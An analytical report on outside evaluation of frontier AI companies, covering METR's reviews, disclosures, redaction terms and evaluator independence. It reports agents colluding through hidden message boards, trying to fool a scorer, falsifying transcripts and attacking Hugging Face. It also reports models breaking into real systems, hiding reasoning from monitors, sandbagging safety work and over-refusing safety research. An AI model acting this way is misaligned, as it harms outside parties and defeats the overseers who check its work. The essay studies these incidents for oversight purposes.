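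- abilities that could cause large-scale harm, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model's capacity to act autonomously

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks. They had also used it to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful research in biology and cybersecurity. The update gives no count of the warnings and no example of a flaw that a company fixed because of one, so it is hard to judge how much difference the exchange makes.

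The arrangement is well suited to jailbreaks, because a trick that works on one model often works on others and a company loses little by passing on a warning. It is less suited to the questions that Anthropic and OpenAI asked in 2025, because a model's tendency to flatter or deceive doesn't fit neatly into the three categories, and each company decides what to report about its own models. In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) says that a developer may also choose to tell a government agency about preliminary results from its internal testing.

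xAI was still outside the Forum in July 2026, when Musk first suggested regular safety calls in his interview with *The Economist*. It could perhaps take part without joining, because the Forum had said in February that it would try sharing information with frontier companies that are not members. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would give these exchanges firmer legal protection. As Claims Journal describes it, the bill would exempt information-sharing about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data.

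### Why rivals restrict each other's access

AI companies that use a rival's models are subject to the same terms as other customers, which usually forbid building a competing product. On 1 August 2025, just after the joint tests, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking this rule. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude's coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was standard industry practice. Anthropic agreed to keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

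That exception is hard to apply because the same connection can serve both safety testing and product research. WIRED's sources said that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, writing, and prompts about self-harm and other sensitive subjects. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba told TechCrunch that the cut-off had nothing to do with the joint exercise. Still, the cut-off shows that a cross-lab tester can normally work only as long as the company it is testing allows it to.

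Companies worry even more about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict it. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique. One American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers thought it was one factor among several.

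A safety tester needs far fewer outputs than a company trying to copy a model. OpenAI's jailbreak test used about 1,200 prompts per model, and its scheming test used 1,300 runs. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A limit of, say, 50,000 exchanges would be more than enough for testing and would make large-scale copying impractical, although a few thousand long, well-chosen transcripts might still be useful to a competitor.

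Distillation is therefore a manageable problem between American companies that already sell to each other, but a much harder one with the Chinese companies that Musk wants to include. Anthropic already bars them from using Claude, and an American company would struggle to explain giving early access to a firm that the US government had accused of copying. A neutral tester that both sides trusted would avoid some of this difficulty, if they could agree on one.

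### What companies have reported about themselves

Cross-lab tests are so rare that most public information about the flaws of frontier models comes from the companies that built them. In a 2025 study with Apollo Research, OpenAI disclosed that o3 had taken covert actions in 13% of tests, and o4-mini in 8.7%. Training the models to reason about rules against scheming cut these rates to 0.4% and 0.3%. OpenAI warned that rare but serious failures remained, and that the rates might have fallen partly because the models recognised they were being tested. In November 2026, it reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

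Companies have also stopped work because of what they found. Nolan (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, and that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks in August. *This Week in AI* (Auton AI News, 2026), a weekly news roundup, reported that OpenAI then halted GPT-6.1 Astra around the start of October because its internal evaluations had detected deceptive behaviour. The roundup also reported an estimated cost of $500,000 a day for reviewing OpenAI's deployed agents.

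A company's bad report about itself deserves a good deal of trust because publishing it goes against the company's interest. But some of these disclosures were less voluntary than they look. One of Anthropic's two incidents happened during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that every major AI company disclosed cyber incidents around that time, and the victim in the best known of them, OpenAI's, was Hugging Face. Keeping quiet is risky when somebody outside the company already knows about a problem. Faults that only the company has seen are a harder test of its willingness to disclose, and outsiders can't count how many of those go unreported.

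Outsiders know even less about how companies use models internally. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". A thorough report on a finished product could easily miss this, because the safeguards for customers may differ from those for the company's own staff and agents.

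### Late and missing safety reports

Companies usually publish their test results in a system card or model card, a document that describes a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. The card is most useful on the day the model is released, but four releases in 2025 show that companies have not always published it then.

| Product | Release | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 |
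| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No separate system card |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 |

A company that publishes its report late may still have run the tests. Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and considered that first version experimental. But the public had been using the model for three weeks before researchers got any account of those tests. Elon Musk's xAI had the longest delay, at six weeks.

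OpenAI did not publish a system card for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model, though it posted some of the model's results on a public web page. A few months later, GPT-4.1 was one of the three models that Anthropic found much more willing to help with misuse. This is probably the best evidence for cross-lab testing, because a rival examined in depth a model that OpenAI had decided did not need a full report. It also suggests that developers should not decide which of their own models count as frontier models.

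### Scorecards

Outside groups grade companies on their safety practices, mostly from public documents. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai each received a D, and Alibaba Cloud received a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent AI from escaping human control or causing a comparable catastrophe.

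A more recent scorecard from Guidelight AI Standards, which graded five companies on their published plans for containing a model that escapes human control, ranked them differently. The design firm ZURB reports in its newsletter that OpenAI came first with 3 out of 5, mainly because it had paused work and described its steps. Anthropic, which tied for first in the earlier index, was among the lowest scorers, as was Meta, which showed no evidence of any plan. The two results are compatible because the index covers a company's safety practices in general, while Guidelight looked at one kind of emergency.

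Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks a company without a public plan is "winging it". But a lawyer told TechCrunch that a company could face a claim for deceptive marketing if it publishes a very specific promise and then breaks it, so a careful company might keep a detailed plan private. Someone grading published documents can't distinguish that company from one with no plan, whereas an evaluator inside the company could ask to see the plan and check whether the staff had ever practised it.

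## What outside reviewers found when they were let in

OpenAI and Anthropic have both let outsiders see much more than a rival could through an API. METR has done most of these reviews, and the table lists its main ones, roughly in order of access.

| Subject | Time | What the reviewers could see |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August 2026 account of misalignment risk | Not stated | The internal version of the report |
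| Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Three weeks | The unredacted report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions |
| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report (2025) | Ten weeks | Much the same, plus a checklist of formal assurances and an interview with one employee |
| The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents (2026) | Six days on site | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages, and nine researchers |
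| The speed of Anthropic's research (2026) | Eleven weeks on site | Internal data, a private risk report, and about 15 interviews |
| Security incidents at Anthropic (from September 2026) | Eight weeks, with an option to extend | Transcripts from before and after the incidents, and staff free to share confidential information |

A company can refuse a review that it expects to be embarrassing, so these cases probably make the industry as a whole look better than it is. It is also seldom clear what a company's own staff would have found on their own, although in a few cases the record shows who noticed a problem first.

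### Checking a company's account of its own risks

In its pilot sabotage report, Anthropic asked whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for instance by poisoning the training data of a future model. It judged the risk very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees with that conclusion, but METR's questions exposed a mistake in the evidence.

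The mistake concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Companies monitor this reasoning for signs of bad intent. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out and act on them anyway. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models' reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A team within Anthropic had also reviewed the draft, but the correction followed METR's question.

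METR wanted to check Anthropic's other answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. It interviewed only one, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. It also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into training. A review like this depends on honest answers, so a developer trying to deceive METR would have had a good chance of succeeding.

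METR was more critical in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covers Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had written that none of 16 employees surveyed thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. But five had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them. Anthropic had disclosed the original answers in the model's system card, so a careful reader could have noticed this without special access.

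Other problems came out only in private correspondence. Anthropic's scan for training tasks that rewarded a model for seeking power had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. A basic manual check then found nothing more worrying in that 4% than in the rest. Anthropic also admitted that methodological faults in one test of hidden sabotage had probably made the model look more capable than it was. This slightly reduced METR's concern about sabotage but made METR more suspicious of the other experiments.

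METR sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic revised its report within a week, and METR then dropped eight objections, two significant and six minor, most of them about vague or unsupported reasoning. METR published reviews of both versions, so readers can see what its criticism achieved. The overall verdict stayed the same. Opus 4.6 had already been on sale for weeks, so the review could not have affected its release.

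METR also reviewed what Anthropic had removed from the public versions. It considered whether the stated reasons were fair, whether the company's interests outweighed the public's, and whether the missing text affected METR's own conclusions. In 2025 it found the redactions small and reasonable. In 2026 there were five redactions, and METR thought that publishing any of them would have some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. But it thought Anthropic could have released some information from one passage, and should have cited operational security as well as public safety in the label on another.

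In May, METR (2026) was harsher about a different Anthropic report, which rated the risk of a catastrophe from AI that automates research as very low. METR accepted that conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but said that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish it. Among other things, Anthropic had relied on a survey so small that one answer mattered, and had counted a missing answer as a "no".

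The lightest of these reviews, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the report. Testing a company's systems directly can reveal more. When METR tested part of Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents in March 2026, it found several new vulnerabilities.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well two of its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, and a research model that it had trained to be unusually persistent and did not intend to release. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and according to OpenAI no model has ever solved 198 of them. Some of those are probably impossible. OpenAI switched off its usual cyber safeguards to see what the models could do, and ran each agent in its own sandbox with no direct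 internet access.

The sandboxes shared one service, a store of software packages called Artifactory. Agents stuck on impossible tasks discovered they could use it to leave each other messages in folder names. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, count about 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and more than 70,000 messages and files. A few agents became organisers and handed out hundreds of assignments. Others risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn how to cheat.

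Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. But they believed an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any answer obtained that way, a check OpenAI had not implemented. They spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, and turned to Hugging Face partly to find records of other ExploitGym runs that might show how it worked.

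On 10 July an agent came across 14 valid Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. The next day agents found flaws that let them run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 agents joined the attack. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

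### Ten weeks of missed warnings

Agents had been using Artifactory this way since the spring. The first known message dates from 12 May, almost ten weeks before OpenAI connected its agents to the attack. Most of what is publicly known about the delay comes from OpenAI's own technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first message for other agents | No known response |
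| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and the internet |
| 27 June | Scanned the research network | Security staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and the message board, and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Staff found that agents had taken administrator control, rebuilt the service, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
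| 8–13 July | Got back onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face | No known response |
| 17 July | | A day after Hugging Face announced a breach, OpenAI asked whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud | An alert led staff to the earlier activity, and then to Hugging Face |

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own breach, which suggested that the two companies were investigating the same attack. OpenAI told the public the next day.

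OpenAI had enough information to act sooner. By 27 June, security staff knew agents were using a message board and trying to move through the network. After the failure in early July, they knew agents had taken over a shared service. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the messages. An outsider might have asked harder questions if someone had told them about the alerts.

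OpenAI stopped all work on the research model on 25 July. It has since tightened the isolation of its sandboxes and begun monitoring the written reasoning of models in research as well as in use. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company developed these measures through its own investigation, with help from the security firm CrowdStrike. It also drew on METR's work in its analysis, but does not say which changes, if any, came from METR.

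midian182, in *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal each demanded answers from Sam Altman. In the letter that Capitol Releases reproduces, the senator asks how OpenAI failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages on public websites over several weeks. He also quotes an OpenAI employee who told Time magazine that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company.

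### What METR added in six days

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, joined them under contract. OpenAI first invited them for two days and gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader search. The extra transcripts greatly changed their understanding of what had happened, so a reviewer who had accepted the first selection would have published a much weaker report.

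The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) notes that people had previously believed only one or two agents carried out the attack. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to steal solutions, but Wijk and colleagues at METR found that they were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked. That seems more worrying, because an agent that studies how to deceive its grader could do the same to other kinds of oversight.

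The two accounts also differ on tampering. Wijk and colleagues found 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which an agent made it look as if it had run one command when the computer had run another. All the examples they found were small and obvious tests. OpenAI said that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. These statements are hard to reconcile, unless those graders and monitors use different records from the ones METR received. A falsified transcript could mislead even an outside reviewer with full access to the company's files.

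OpenAI limited METR's review to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. Those questions excluded the earlier message boards, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of its safeguards, and its plans to fix them. The public has only OpenAI's account of how it missed the warnings. Fortune (2026) cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said people would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer restricted a crash investigation like this. Fortune called for a regulator that could compel companies to hand over evidence.

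The team disclosed two further weaknesses. It had too much text to read, so it relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made many mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and the team could not rule out that the agents had lied to it. The team also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. Investigators who need an invitation will always have some reason to soften their criticism, though the team stands by its conclusions.

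### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's longest review had a narrower subject, the speed at which Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. METR kept the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company between 12 August and 29 October. METR estimated that the company's index of model capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration.

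METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written privately. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement sounded far more certain than Anthropic was, though it was not exactly false.

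METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models it had on 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This is probably the best support so far for Amodei's argument about self-reporting, because nobody could have discovered the difference between the two accounts by testing a model.

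Anthropic's redactions still prevent the public from checking METR's reasoning. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. But they have to trust METR's judgment on a question where its own estimates vary widely.

Long visits also give evaluators valuable secrets to protect. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of its system that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. If several evaluators each work at several companies, attackers will have many more places to try.

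### Incidents at Anthropic

Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions, deceived the people running them, or both. The Decoder says the incidents involved agents from all the major AI companies, not just OpenAI. METR responded to the Hugging Face attack by asking companies to log such incidents and let outsiders investigate the worst.

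After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records of 141,006 test runs and reported on 30 July that it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. In August, while collecting transcripts to give to METR, its staff discovered a set that the search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The company found the missing transcripts before METR had examined anything, because the prospect of an outside review made it assemble its records more carefully.

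All four incidents happened during cybersecurity exercises built by an outside partner. The prompts described the exercises as simulations without internet access, but the partner's systems were connected to the internet by mistake. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target.

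The fourth incident dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Two months later, METR agreed that Opus 4.6 carried very little risk of catastrophe, partly because weeks of public use had produced no major incident. METR had also warned that the model might be misbehaving in undetected ways. This concern was justified, because an early version had already broken into real systems without METR or, apparently, Anthropic knowing. A reviewer who depends on the company's records will usually miss what the company has overlooked.

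Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Its researchers later reran parts of the transcripts with the evidence altered. Mythos 5 mostly kept attacking even when they made it clearer that the targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that the company had relied too heavily on what the model said it believed.

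That is a serious correction for a company to make about itself, and it came before any findings from METR. But Anthropic knew METR would read the same transcripts, so it had an extra reason to get the explanation right.

METR's inquiry at Anthropic has much broader terms than its investigation at OpenAI. METR can look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic has said it will allow as much time as METR considers necessary. The first eight weeks should have ended in November, but no findings seem to have appeared by early December.

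### What government testers have found

Musk doubts that officials have the expertise to judge a frontier model. Britain and the United States have tried to solve this by hiring specialists, Britain at its AI Security Institute and the United States at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both bodies test models by agreement with the companies.

In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a method of hijacking the agent could have taken control of the session and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI also said the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse,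 and that some of the reports led to engineering changes.

Anthropic published a similar account that month. Government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets around a model's safeguards on many kinds of forbidden requests. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards because blocking only that method would have left similar ones open.

These findings took expertise. CAISI's attack combined ordinary software flaws with a weakness specific to AI agents, and OpenAI's own engineers had not found it. Musk's objection may well apply to a typical government department, but not to these two teams. Still, the companies published these accounts, and a flaw fixed within a day reflects well on them. The institutes may also have reported problems that the companies rejected or were slow to fix.

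The British institute also noticed that earlier Claude models often refused to help with AI safety research. Anthropic later reported a significant improvement in Opus 4.6. METR at first wanted more analysis of the reason, but withdrew its objection after Anthropic explained the change privately. It isn't clear whether the institute's findings prompted the improvement.

Expert testers can also cause the harm they are looking for. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an incident that the British institute reported on 4 August 2026, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic had been just as exposed to this danger in their own tests.

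None of this fully addresses Musk's point about release decisions. Testers can show that an attack on ChatGPT Agent works, and engineers can then fix the vulnerability. Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release also means deciding how much of the remaining risk other people should bear, and rival AI companies have no special expertise in that.

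## Who chooses, pays and edits the outside evaluators

METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI invited it to, and OpenAI chose the seven questions it could answer. METR is financially independent of the AI companies, but it is less independent in how it is selected, what methods it uses and what it publishes. Accenture, which Anthropic has hired as an embedded evaluator, depends on the company for money as well as in these other areas.

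### Who picks the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, which worries some experts, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Factories in Gujarat also chose their own auditors, with poor results. A company that can pick from several evaluators will probably end up with the one it finds most agreeable, even if all of them are honest.

Companies can also turn testers away. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British government's AI institute. Two weeks later METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, *Updates*), so Anthropic was still allowing outside testing but choosing who did it.

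Voluntary reviews can also lose their worst cases. METR reviewed four companies in spring 2026, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the need for good working relationships shaped the terms. The terms included a "silent exit option", which presumably let a company drop out without the public hearing about it. If six companies had joined such a review and the two with the most embarrassing results had left, readers would see four fairly reassuring cases and never learn of the others. METR was right to disclose the option, but nobody can correct for departures without knowing how many there were.

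Anthropic is widening its choice of evaluators. In October it said it was working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face. Hugging Face knows better than most what a runaway agent can do, but it also hosts freely available models that compete with Anthropic's, so it may have some of a rival's motives.

### Who pays

METR is funded mainly by donations. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier companies. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. Britain's AI Security Institute also supports it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 METR announced that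 it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months.

AI companies give METR valuable free use of their models. Thieves who stole a METR key in March used about $600,000 of free credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own work uses so much and partly because it had no bill to check. If a company withdrew its credits, METR's research would become more expensive, but this would hardly close it down. Losing early access to models would hurt more, because METR can't buy that elsewhere.

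Some of METR's peers rely heavily on one donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists at least $34 million since March 2025 from Coefficient Giving (the philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy), including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch measures AI progress and does not inspect companies, but an evaluator funded this way would face a similar question about its independence. The donor may have strong views about AI, even though it has no model of its own under review.

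Anthropic pays Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic conceded, when it announced the arrangement, that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend $1 billion over five years, or about $400 million a year combined. That is more than five times the sum METR raised, even if METR spent it all in one year. Most of the money for outside evaluation could soon come from a company being evaluated and its contractor.

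Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. Its experience of how customers use the models may help it find faults that a research group would miss. But a finding that scared customers away from AI would hurt Accenture's main business as well as Anthropic, so its assurances deserve more caution than its criticisms.

### Ties to effective altruism and to the companies

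METR's critics are more concerned about its people than its funding. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluation groups too close to the top AI companies, and that critics have singled out individuals at METR for ties to effective altruism. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR.

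METR replied that it takes no money from frontier companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, it must disclose in its reports any conflict it can't remove. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that former employees of frontier companies are well suited to judging frontier models.

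The two complaints imply opposite biases, since having friends at the companies would tend to make an evaluator too forgiving, not too alarmed. METR's record doesn't fit either complaint very well, because METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low while criticising the evidence Anthropic gave. That doesn't rule out bias in a particular case. Most professions would want people to disclose a marriage to someone who later joins the board of the company's foundation, whatever the dates.

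Consulting firms would have interests too. Eric Syphard, who heads AI at the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that evaluations tend to measure performance and often fail to check how frequently models create software vulnerabilities. He may well be right, but Booz Allen sells evaluations and could profit from filling that gap.

### Promises of editorial independence

In September 2026, Amodei and OpenAI promised evaluators freedom over what they published. On 13 October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what evaluators published.

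| Date in 2026 | What the companies offered or sought |
|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei promises that evaluators can publish key findings "without editorial control" |
| 22 September | OpenAI publishes a document supporting evaluators' editorial independence while protecting confidential information |
| Until at least 5 October | Both companies want strict control over what evaluators publish |
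| 8 October | Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seem to have moved on |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments |
| 5 November | METR publishes two reviews under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information |

The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff would take what they had learned to a rival. These fears are reasonable, because the companies' value depends heavily on knowing how to train models. But another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge the risk can also be what a company treats as crucial intellectual property. In 2025, for example, METR asked whether training had taught Claude to hide its intentions, and the answer depended on details of how Anthropic trains its models.

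Both companies disputed parts of the story. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports Anthropic's reply that evaluators it already knows decide their own methods, findings and publications. But with firms it has not worked with before, Anthropic reserves a right to review and approve reports until they know its models better. OpenAI denied seeking a say over entire reports. Its usual practice, according to the company, is to take out secret details, and evaluators are free to disclose any large cuts.

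Summaries of the Reuters story differ on whether evaluators can publish confidential details without the company's consent. According to Stan, one contract allows it, while Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that some contracts forbid it. Radar Digital's version seems much more likely because it matches the redaction rights that METR has described and the fears that both companies expressed.

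In his essay, Amodei reserved a right for Anthropic to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but ruled out redacting a finding merely because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's stated practice is roughly consistent with this. Anthropic's right to approve reports from new evaluators is not, because a company that can withhold approval has editorial control even if it never uses it. The right would also apply to new evaluators, who depend most on making a good first impression.

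### What redaction does to a report

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, took the October announcement to mean that Anthropic could no longer veto METR's conclusions. That appears correct, but it covers only the conclusions. The terms METR described in November let Anthropic redact any non-public information, which on paper is broader than the categories in Amodei's essay. METR had started that review in August, so the terms may be older than the essay. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on it. METR had the same rights in its review of Anthropic's risk report.

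An evaluator with no duty of confidence would see very little, because no company would show it anything a competitor could use. So Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, seems to have gone too far when he told Krywko that a company which reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, made the better objection that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". At present, the company decides whether a passage is proprietary or just embarrassing.

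The right to disclose a redaction helps only if redactions are unusual. Suppose 20 out of 100 reviews turn up something embarrassing, and the company redacts important evidence in 19 of them. If it does the same in 8 of the 80 harmless reviews, there is a 70% chance that a redacted review contains something embarrassing. If it redacts 64 of the 80 for commercial reasons, the chance is only 23%, barely above the 20% for all reviews. Anthropic gave a commercial reason for its heavy redactions in November. If heavy redaction for commercial reasons becomes normal, readers will learn almost nothing from being told that a report was redacted.

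An independent referee could settle such disputes. METR already judges whether redactions are fair, but it has no power to restore the text. A referee bound to secrecy, whom neither side could dismiss, could read the disputed passage and order the company to release it, but none of the proposals includes one.

Other changes are not visible to readers of the final report. Radar Digital notes that METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of the Hugging Face investigation after OpenAI commented on a draft. The investigators said they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions beyond the exclusions they listed. Comments from a company can correct real mistakes. In its spring review of four companies, METR sent the draft only a week ahead, as notice rather than for approval, but still made minor edits in response. Publishing a company's comments alongside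 the final report would show readers what had changed at the company's request.

### Who sets the method

Reuters reports that the companies and evaluators had also discussed having company employees watch embedded teams as they worked, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Observers might stop an evaluator from copying a training recipe, but they would also hear the evaluator's questions, and staff would probably be less frank with a colleague in the room. Having observers present only when evaluators view the most sensitive files, and keeping them out of interviews, would protect most of the secrets while interfering less with the evaluation.

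The ban on working at two companies could do more harm, depending on whether it applies to people or to whole organisations. If it applies only to people, METR can send separate teams to OpenAI and Anthropic. If it covers organisations, each company will have its own evaluator, which can't compare it with competitors and can't easily afford to lose it as a client. A ban on organisations would also rule out a shared auditor for a coordinated pause.

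Even an evaluator with generous terms may not learn much. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that access alone is not evidence, and examines how to turn companies' promises of access into useful results. Access lets an evaluator gather evidence, but that evidence must bear on a definite claim. "The company takes safety seriously" is too vague to check, but logs could disprove "Nobody has run this model internally without monitoring since June" if the evaluator knows that the logs are complete.

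When six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). She was not neutral, because Hugging Face was itself in early talks about evaluating Anthropic, but the experiments on access and auditing support her point. A second team can repeat a test of a model if the first recorded the set-up, but would find it much harder to reproduce six people's impressions of how a company works. Anthropic accepts that no standards yet exist for how embedded evaluators should report what they find, so two honest teams could see the same thing and write very different reports.

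### Sharing an office

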